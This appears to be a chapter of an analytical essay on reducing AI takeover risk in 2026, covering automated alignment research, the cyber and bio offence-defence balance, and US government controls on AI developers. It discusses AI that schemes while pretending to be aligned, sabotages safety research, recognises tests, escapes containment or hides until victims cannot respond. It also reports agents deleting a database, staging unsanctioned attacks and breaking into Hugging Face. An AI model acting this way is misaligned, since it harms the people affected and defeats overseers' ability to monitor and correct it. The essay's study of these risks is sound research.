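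Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) lists convincing demonstrations of the danger as one way an aligned AI could reduce the risk. An AI can do something alarming in a controlled test without being able to take over the world, and nobody can show officials such evidence until the AI exists. But a demonstration does not shut down anyone's project, and an AI weak enough to be safe may not frighten anyone. Christiano expects no strong agreement about the risk until AI systems already pose a meaningful annual risk of extinction. In 2019 he gave humanity about a 50% chance of rising to a new challenge, and covid made him less confident. Compared with Yudkowsky, he still thinks a change of policy is much more likely and a secret takeover by an AI company much harder.

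Security repair fails the test in a different way. AI does add something new, because engineers could never check all the world's software by hand. But an AI that can find flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations. The safety came from controlling who used the model, not from the model being weak. Even if defenders repaired flaws faster than attackers used them, which is far from certain, another developer could still train an unsafe AI on its own computers. Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) also points out that better security would make it harder for states to sabotage each other's projects by cyberattack, which some versions of the MAIM strategy depend on.

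Carlsmith suggests that AI could support treaties by helping negotiators find deals, helping engineers design chips that monitor their own use, and carrying out inspections that both sides trust and that protect private information. An inspecting AI might need only narrow abilities. People can already do much of this work, since the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on cameras, power meters and visiting officials. AI might mainly help by making inspections acceptable to governments that will not let a rival's officials see their secrets. Each government would still have to believe that the AI was not working for the other side. The AI could report a state that refused to join, but somebody else would have to stop that state. Carlsmith calls using AI in military enforcement one of the scariest applications.

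None of these three is a pivotal weak act, but a developer can combine them. Christiano argues that no single act needs to be pivotal to reduce the risk greatly, and Carlsmith describes a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", in which many people and AI systems each do a small part. Suppose demonstrations, security repairs and inspections each halved the risk from every one of the nine other developers in the ten-developer example. One would cut the chance of catastrophe from 86.7% to 61.6%, two to 37.6%, and all three to 21.2%.

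That is a large improvement from measures that all fail Yudkowsky's test, so the test is too strict a guide to what is worth doing. But a 21.2% chance of catastrophe is still unsafe, and if the developers took the same risks in three successive periods, the chance would be 51%. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* prefers the phrase "AI defense system" to "pivotal act", because nobody knows what form the protection will take. The review says that any form of protection still requires an aligned AI capable enough to be part of it.

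### An AI that is useful but cannot take over

The fourth candidate is an AI that speeds up alignment research, so that each generation of AI helps align the next. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI does more and more of the research that makes AI stronger. In the safety loop, AI that people can already use safely helps them align stronger models, measure how dangerous those models are, and hold back development when necessary. People stay in control if the safety loop outpaces the capability loop or restrains it.

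Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a range in which AIs are capable enough to radically improve all this but have no realistic way to take power from humanity. Whether an AI could take power depends on the precautions around it as well as its capabilities, so better security and monitoring would extend the range upwards. Carlsmith calls the range above this the "spicy zone", where the AI could take over and people rely on it not wanting to. Yudkowsky, in effect, puts every AI strong enough to protect the world in the spicy zone.

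Carlsmith's plan is to reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible, get the AIs to do their best safety work, and have them do a lot of it. The fifth step is "Hopefully things are a lot better after that."

The most important work would be alignment research. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* sets the goal of building an AI that safely does this research at least as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself meet that goal. People might be able to build such an AI even if they could not align a superintelligence unaided.

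Such an AI would help the leader's alignment methods keep up with the leader's models, until the leader had either an aligned AI strong enough to protect the world or a method good enough for the others to adopt. It would not stop anyone else's project, so the fourth candidate is more a way of reaching a stronger AI safely than a replacement for one.

Christiano gives reasons to expect a useful range. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, which makes it harder for an AI to hide its abilities. Before anyone has an AI that can design microscopic machines, they should have one that can do something slightly less impressive. By the time AIs can double the pace of AI research, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He also rejects point 11, because he expects early powerful AIs to handle large projects by combining many smaller tasks that they have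 practised with quick feedback. They would do this in teams that at first include many people. But he agrees that the problem remains, because if people cannot solve alignment, AIs might not either.

### Objections to the middle range

Carlsmith names three main objections. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad, and so unable to get the AI to produce the good kind. A power-seeking AI may sabotage safety research while doing other work properly. And any AI capable enough to help may already be able to take over. Even if there is a range of capability in which an AI can help but cannot take over, the leading developers may pass through it too quickly to use it.

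An AI that studies the motives of AIs might also start to ask what it wants. Carlsmith doubts the claim, which he has heard from others, that every AI doing serious science at the level of the best humans would scheme by default, meaning it would seek power while pretending to be aligned. He thinks today's models are very unlikely to be scheming, and that the first AIs able to do alignment research may resemble them if they arrive soon. An AI may also be able to do individual research tasks without long-term goals of its own. As a last resort, people could get work from an AI that might be scheming, if they could check the work thoroughly and keep the AI from escaping. Carlsmith says this approach should scare people and should be temporary.

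A reader of the earlier essay objected that humanity's survival depends on how safe every developer's AI is, not only the leader's. This is the most important objection when only one developer has solved alignment. Carlsmith replied that he had deliberately kept the model simple. But if a leader stops in the sweet spot and its closest competitors are only weeks or months behind, they will soon pass it. To stay there for a year, the leader would need its competitors' agreement or a government's help. Carlsmith thinks a pause is worth more in the sweet spot than before it, because AIs can use the time for safety work. He also accepts that people have good reason to doubt a developer that races towards danger and promises to stop at the last moment.

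### When the last model's methods fail on the next

A common worry about having each generation of AI help align the next is that a method may work on one model and fail on its successor. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* illustrates this with Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam vehicle of 1769. Earlier steam engines pumped water and needed no brakes. Cugnot's vehicle had none either, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. Engineers could learn from that crash, but a superintelligence with a comparable fault might pass the tests that exposed its predecessor's faults and then escape before its developer could adjust the method.

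*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) replies that each step can be small. Developers only have to get from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then to GPT-5.5, and so on, so the methods that worked on GPT-3 don't need to work on GPT-5.4. In the discussion, one critic answered that this relies on the AI doing nothing drastic before developers have updated their defences. Another argued from Anthropic's own reports that the grounds for confidence in its models' alignment were getting weaker. Developers' tests work partly because models are not yet good at covering up their misbehaviour, but they are getting better at it.

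How much small steps help depends on how many faults developers catch in time. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation has a 10% chance that the old method fails. If developers catch and repair nine failures in ten, the chance that at least one gets past them in ten generations is 9.6%. If they catch only half, it is 40.1%. Weaker tests therefore matter even if alignment itself gets no harder. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which is evidence for the critics.

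### What 10,000 agents proved

In 2026, AI settled major mathematical problems, which is some of the best evidence about whether an AI can do more than people can without anyone having to trust it. For example, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that, according to the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids move, a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at least when a smooth outside force acts on it. Mathematicians had asked whether this was possible for about 90 years.

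OpenAI started its attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem on 1 September, with groups of AI agents working on different versions of it. About 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without friction in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that result, and used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and had the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra spent 17 more hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An OpenAI researcher told Quanta Magazine, for *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, that the computing cost several million dollars.

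AI can now do things that people had failed to do for decades, and people can safely accept the result because Lean checks each step the same way whether or not the agents were honest. OpenAI's system is the closest so far to the theorem-proving AI that Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed.

The agents may still have been capable enough to be dangerous. OpenAI used a general model, "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", that could run code and read stored copies of web pages. It kept the model isolated and monitored. Astra, which wrote the Lean version, carried out unsanctioned attacks in the AI Security Institute's simulations. Ten thousand agents that can cooperate on a proof for days might also cooperate on an attack. The Lean check made the proof trustworthy, but it didn't make the agents trustworthy on other tasks.

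OpenAI had begun training the model on 28 August, only eight days before the agents found the proof, and it switched to a further-trained version during the attempt. A developer whose models improve that fast may not stay in a useful and safe range for long unless it decides to stop.

### Work that nobody can check with a proof

Some alignment research also produces results that are easy to check. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment on getting a strong model to learn from a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which ran their own experiments and shared ideas on a forum, reached 0.97 after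 five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* concludes that automating this kind of research is already practical.

But the improvement did not carry over to production models, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. This is a small example of a method failing on the next model, and it did little harm. By August, automated researchers had found a method that made one model less deceptive and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. That is more encouraging, though a jump to superintelligence would be much bigger.

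Carlsmith divides research by how people judge it. In some work they only need to see whether a number has improved. In ordinary science they use experiments and mathematics, and they have a good record of telling correct answers from wrong ones. In philosophy, forecasting and some alignment research, they can only think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing. Carlsmith is hopeful because AIs could do much of the experimental research first, including experiments on how to judge the rest, such as testing whether an AI assistant helps people spot a bad argument.

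AI does best at work whose results are easy to check. Capability research has many measurable goals, so AI could speed it up more than alignment research.

A plan to stop other projects is even harder to check in advance. A plan to make governments close nine companies could fail because a minister changed her mind or a company moved its computers, and opponents would respond to each step. The only full test would be to carry it out. Christiano argues that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field, and the Navier–Stokes proof is an extreme example. Yudkowsky thinks an AI whose plans people could fully understand beforehand would be weaker than humans at that kind of work. Yudkowsky has the better case for plans against opponents who fight back, though people could still check parts of such a plan. For instance, a proof that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw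 would help with security whatever other countries did.

Even in mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine, people still had to confirm that the statement Lean checked meant the same as the original problem. For Navier–Stokes, they could compare it with the official description that the mathematician Charles Fefferman had written for the prize. Nobody has written a comparable description of an aligned AI, and a proof about an AI's behaviour would be only as useful as the definition it started from.

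## Whether defenders with safe AI can keep up with attackers

A developer that won't risk using its aligned AI to stop other projects could still use it to protect people from them. This works only if defenders can keep up with attackers who also have powerful AI. The offence–defence balance describes whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. One measure of it is how much an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar of defence. A tool that lowers this from $3 to $1 moves the balance towards attackers, even if both sides use it.

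### The argument from history

People who expect defenders to keep up point out that the balance between attack and defence seems to have survived many technological revolutions. Between 1400 and 2013, the share of people who died in war each year rose and fell with almost no long-term trend, although armies went from swords to airstrikes. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and hackers still haven't made the internet unusable. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without any visible increase in biological attacks. This may be because nearly every attacker also has something to defend. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a tool that favours attack also makes the attackers easier to attack.

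These figures are poor measures of the balance. War deaths depend heavily on how long countries are willing to fight, and the First World War was one of the deadliest even though its trenches strongly favoured defenders. The internet looks safe partly because people put valuable things online only when they can protect them. Encryption has also clearly shifted the balance a long way toward defenders. In the Second World War, governments could break each other's codes with teams of brilliant people. Today anyone can download free encryption software that, as far as anyone knows, no government can break directly. Without that shift, there would be far less banking and shopping online, but the rate of online theft might be just as stable.

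Even if the balance between attack and defence always recovers, it may swing too far first. The yearly death rate from war has ranged from about 1 to about 100 per 100,000 people, and a swing of that size in a deadlier field could be disastrous. The historical record also includes only swings that civilisation survived. The explanation that the balance recovers because attackers have something to defend does not apply to a terrorist with nothing to lose, or to an AI that has no need to keep people alive.

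RUSI, a British defence think tank, draws a narrower lesson from the easy-to-use hacking tools of the 2000s. Attackers adopted them, but serious defenders also used them to test their own systems. Such tools often do the most damage before defenders adapt. The first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly told Computer Weekly that security can hold up, but only with sustained effort and good policy over many years. Even if history is a good guide to the long run, an attacker with a new kind of AI might need only the first few months, before defenders have adapted.

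### Project Glasswing

Cybersecurity in 2026 is the best test so far of whether defenders can keep up, because attackers and defenders both gained much stronger AI within a few months. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The programme was an attempt to create an adaptation buffer.

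The defenders found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May they had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. The internet company Cloudflare found 400 of these in its most important systems. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two releases earlier.

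Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Far fewer flaws had completed the process than had entered it.

| Open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's estimate of serious flaws | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessed flaws that were real | 1,587 |
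| Assessed flaws that were real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported serious flaws that maintainers had repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired about 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because each serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix. Anthropic expected many more repairs soon because most reports were recent, and it may have missed repairs that maintainers didn't announce. Companies working on their own code were much faster, using a publicly available Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

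In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, many in neglected industries such as power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it predicted that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, 143 days after the project began and 87 days after the expansion. Fasano and colleagues treat this release as the end of the defenders' head start, although GLM-5.3 may not have fully matched Mythos Preview.

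In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others published a letter calling for quick action, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). They hoped to make computers much safer during "the defenders' window," but that window was already closing for anyone without access to Mythos Preview.

### Why repair matters more than discovery

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have a chance *p* of finding any one of them. Defenders repair a share *r* of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. Attackers are then left with an average of 100 × *p* × (1 − *r* × *p*) usable flaws.

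| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if defenders repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If defenders repair everything they find, better tools help attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern that Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described in 2019. If defenders repair only half of what they find, every improvement helps attackers. So even when both sides have equally good AI, which side gains the advantage can depend on how fast defenders make repairs.

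Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* expects defenders to keep up with attackers, at least for Firefox. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's makers know about it. Until 2026, Mozilla's engineers thought eliminating zero-days was unrealistic, and aimed only to make attacks so expensive that very few people could afford them. They now write that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

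The evidence for this is mixed. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that a newer model had found 81 more flaws in Firefox. That is far fewer than 271, which may mean that flaws are running out. But it also means that a stronger model could still find flaws after months of intensive repair. And few organisations could follow Mozilla's advice to put nearly all their other work aside.

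### Attacks in the autumn

On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. Repairs had therefore sped up since May, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number of flaws attackers exploited.

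Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they relied on well-known weaknesses. This fits Horne's description. Attackers were not competing with Mozilla to find new flaws, because they could still get in through old ones that organisations had never fixed.

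Other countries saw similar trouble. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, more than seven times the spring rate. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, but the count does not show how many. The FBI warned on 5 December that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

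These reports suggest that attackers gained something in the autumn, but they don't measure how much, because nobody counts the attacks that better defences prevented. The timing fits GLM-5.3's release but doesn't prove that the release was the cause, since attackers were also using stolen access to closed models.

### Epoch AI's Firefox test

Publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was, which puts anyone who has not yet received the fix in more danger. In June, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 recent fixes to the core of Windows and 18 to Firefox, and the model built eight working attacks from each set. It completed the Windows attacks within 18 hours. A Windows fix typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the computers an organisation manages, according to SecurityWeek.

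In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that someone with a freely available model could do much the same. They and colleagues at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, giving it only information that an outsider could have had when each version came out. Each time, GLM-5.3 used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

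The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including building a realistic test environment, so a first attempt would not be cheap. The researchers told the model that this was a security exercise, and no safeguard stopped them. They spent about the same on Chrome and failed to break in, which suggests that good defences still matter, although a stronger model might succeed. They make no claim about the overall balance between attackers and defenders.

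Even so, the test weakens Mozilla's earlier strategy of making attacks too expensive for most people. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them faster. Mozilla and Google already update their browsers every week, but that is slow if an attack takes less than two days to build. The researchers also reported a separate flaw that the most recent attacks had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

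### The cryptography statement

Cryptography has long been one of the defenders' greatest advantages, and AI has begun to find weaknesses in it. In July, Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a method of signing digital messages designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither discovery affected any system in use. Finding HAWK's weakness before people depended on it helped defenders, because changing a proposal is much easier than replacing working software.

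By December, the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had found more weaknesses in cryptography. They told the government about them and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency wanted further work limited to a small team working with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

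As with Project Glasswing, the leaders found a danger first and limited who could use it. But cryptography takes much longer to repair than a browser. A new algorithm works only when the computers at both ends of a connection use it, and some of those computers are in bank cards, cars and power stations. An attacker who recorded encrypted messages before the switch could still read them afterwards. NIST, the American standards agency, published its first main standards for quantum-resistant encryption in 2024 and plans to phase out the older methods by 2035. That transition is much longer than a lead of several months over other developers.

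Restricting the findings also assumes that nobody else will make them soon. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because discoveries may not stay within one country or a few laboratories. Outsiders also need a way to judge how serious a restricted finding is. Cryptography Engineering (2026) notes that a complete attack is easy to check by running it, whereas a small improvement on known attacks may need a formal proof and human experts to confirm that the proof is about the right question. If the companies keep the details secret, few such experts will see them.

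### Good practice and slow repair

The hopeful view of events in 2026 relies on the NCSC's finding that good security practice can prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. Organisations don't need AI to close forgotten accounts, require a second proof of identity at login or keep their software up to date. The automated attacks were also easy to detect because they were noisy, although the NCSC warned that later tools might be quieter.

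This finding is about the attacks organisations could prevent, and they may actually prevent fewer. Suppose good practice stops 99% of attacks, but only half of organisations follow it and every attack on the others succeeds. More than half of all attacks then succeed. Attackers can also keep trying. A defence that stops 99% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts, and AI has made repeated attempts easy.

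Good security practice may also protect less as models improve. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than those in earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not get these results. But if open-weight models match these abilities after the usual delay of some months, attackers will not need to get past those safeguards.

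Repairs are slow for good reasons. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that technical staff often have to test a fix in case it crashes their systems, and that many fixes require shutting something down. Rushing can also cause problems. During a series of large outages in November, the US director of national intelligence blamed one at the National Security Agency on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attack had caused them.

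Unlike attackers, defenders cannot tolerate an AI that fails or breaks things. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* repeats a saying among security experts that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. While an attacker has to work out how to get in, a defender may also have to persuade a hospital to replace a machine or accept an hour without its records. David Chismon, the NCSC official who wrote the article, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

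Solving alignment would help defenders. Many organisations will not let an AI repair their live systems without supervision because it could cause serious damage, as an agent did when it deleted PocketOS's database. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes a British plan for AI agents that would look for weaknesses and respond to attacks across the country. The plan's requirements include reliable and explainable AI. A method that made agents trustworthy could let them do in minutes what now takes people weeks. Attackers would gain less from the same method because they already tolerate unreliable agents.

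Defenders also need access to good models. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued GLM-5.3 would give open-source developers and small security teams tools that a few closed companies had controlled. The argument has some merit, since volunteers maintain much of the software that Project Glasswing scanned. But volunteers would still have to repair the flaws these tools helped them find, and an attacker with the same tools needs only one unrepaired flaw.

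Attackers probably gained more from AI than defenders did in the autumn of 2026, mostly at the expense of organisations with weak security. The long-term result is much less certain. Mozilla's experience shows that a skilled, well-funded team can repair flaws faster than they accumulate, but there is little evidence yet that hospitals, water companies and volunteer maintainers can do the same.

### Biological attacks

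Biological defence is harder because it needs physical things. A software company can send the same repair to a billion devices at almost no extra cost, but companies have to test and manufacture a vaccine, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. Moderna designed its covid vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. Britain gave the first Pfizer–BioNTech dose outside a trial that December, nearly eleven months after the genome came out. AI might make design even faster, but design took up little of that time.

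If infections in an epidemic double every four days, 100 cases become about 3.3 million in 60 days. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, aims to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even a vaccine produced that quickly would come far too late unless other measures slowed the spread. Countries would need to have protective masks, clean indoor air and screening of DNA orders in place before an attack, and an aligned AI cannot supply these by itself.

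Attackers face physical obstacles too. They need equipment, materials and practical skill, and they may infect themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a 2025 trial in which the research organisation Active Site tested how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Of the 153 participants, some could use AI and the others only the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

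That result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but late-2026 models are far more capable. Meta's "high risk" finding for Muse Spark is more recent, though it comes from tests of the model rather than of beginners in a laboratory. The evidence does not show that AI has already given attackers the advantage in biology. But a head start of a few months would help defenders less there than in cybersecurity, because they can learn from thousands of small break-ins every year but may get only one chance to respond to an engineered pandemic.

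### When the AI itself is the attacker

All the attackers in Britain's autumn reports were people using AI, which is misuse rather than loss of control, but some of the lessons apply to both. Once a flaw is repaired, neither a criminal nor an AI with its own aims can exploit it, and an AI that wanted to copy itself across the internet would need computers to break into. In the Hugging Face incident, no human attacker directed OpenAI's agents. OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Faster detection and response would also help against AI that acts without human direction.

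Criminals usually want money, and most of their attacks leave the victim able to recover and improve its defences. But an AI trying to take control would have reason to stay hidden until its victims could no longer respond. Defenders might therefore fail to notice it in time, even though automated attacks are easy to notice in 2026. Repairing software also would not stop an AI from persuading people to help it or misusing access that its owners had given it, and an AI running on its developer's computers might not need to break in.

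Defenders also had the better models in 2026. Project Glasswing worked as well as it did because the most capable model belonged to a company that wanted to protect people from it. If the developer that solves alignment also has the lead, its AI could keep finding flaws before the other nine developers' AIs did, and strategy-stealing would be more plausible. If a careless developer led by the same few months, its unaligned AI could find flaws first, and defenders would be exposed, like Firefox users waiting for a fix.

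## How far governments have reached in controlling AI developers since 2025

A head start helps defenders only if the next developer to gain a dangerous ability chooses to wait or is forced to. In June 2026 the American government made one company wait 19 days. Under most other measures since 2025, governments ask developers for information or cooperation. These measures differ in which developers they bind, whether they require any safety method, and what happens to a developer that refuses.

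### The June order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials help to choose.

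The order requires no safety method. Its tests concern hacking, so officials could examine a model thoroughly without learning anything about its aims. The order also disclaims any licensing requirement, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking a rule. Just Security, a website on national security law, points out that the order relies on no statute. To make the scheme compulsory, the president would have needed an existing legal power or a new act of Congress.

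Trump administration officials finished their AI framework in early August and kept it secret. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release. It relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the U.S. government, which matters little to Chinese developers. The administration had also considered putting Chinese developers on a trade blacklist and letting American companies host Chinese models only if they accepted liability for security breaches, but in August it had not decided on either measure. These measures would limit how Americans use Chinese models but would not stop Chinese companies from building them.

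### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive covering its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department normally uses export controls to restrict foreign access to sensitive goods. This directive barred every foreign national from using the models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for all its customers to be sure of complying.

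The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to get around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic obeyed, but argued that the same standard would stop every leading company from releasing new models. It also said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Customers got the models back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

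Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary, because officials had no agreed test or threshold and acted only after the release. The government's motives were also unclear, because the Department of Defense had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. The directive had all three features of extraordinary government action that Kapoor and Narayanan had described in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. It restricted people before any harm had happened, burdened people who were not the wrongdoers, and bypassed the normal lawmaking process.

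Hundreds of millions of people lost access to a model because of one letter, and Anthropic's competitors noticed. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

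The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events turned a voluntary scheme into a compulsory one. Few American companies would refuse a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The left-leaning think tank accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, but fears that a president could secretly favour some companies or partners over others. The free-market James Madison Institute warned that a regulatory choke point would become a political tool. Both concerns are reasonable, but an unwritten licence has a more basic weakness as a check on careless developers, since it works only on companies with something to lose in the United States.

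### Promises and bills

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The White House published the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company should have an internal team monitoring model safety, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors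 to finish. The companies set the standards themselves, and their promise to meet the deadlines is not legally binding.

Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government.

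Congress had many AI proposals before it but had passed none of the main ones by early December. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, an early proposal, would have required large developers to accept independent audits and report serious incidents under uniform national rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI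 bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious bills on offer in December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. A revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before each release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally.

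The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the government's testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. If one developer found a working alignment method, a regulator with these powers could probably require the others to use it or an equally good one. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and officials could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

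Emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to take effect. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, AI would be doing tasks 32 times as long by then.

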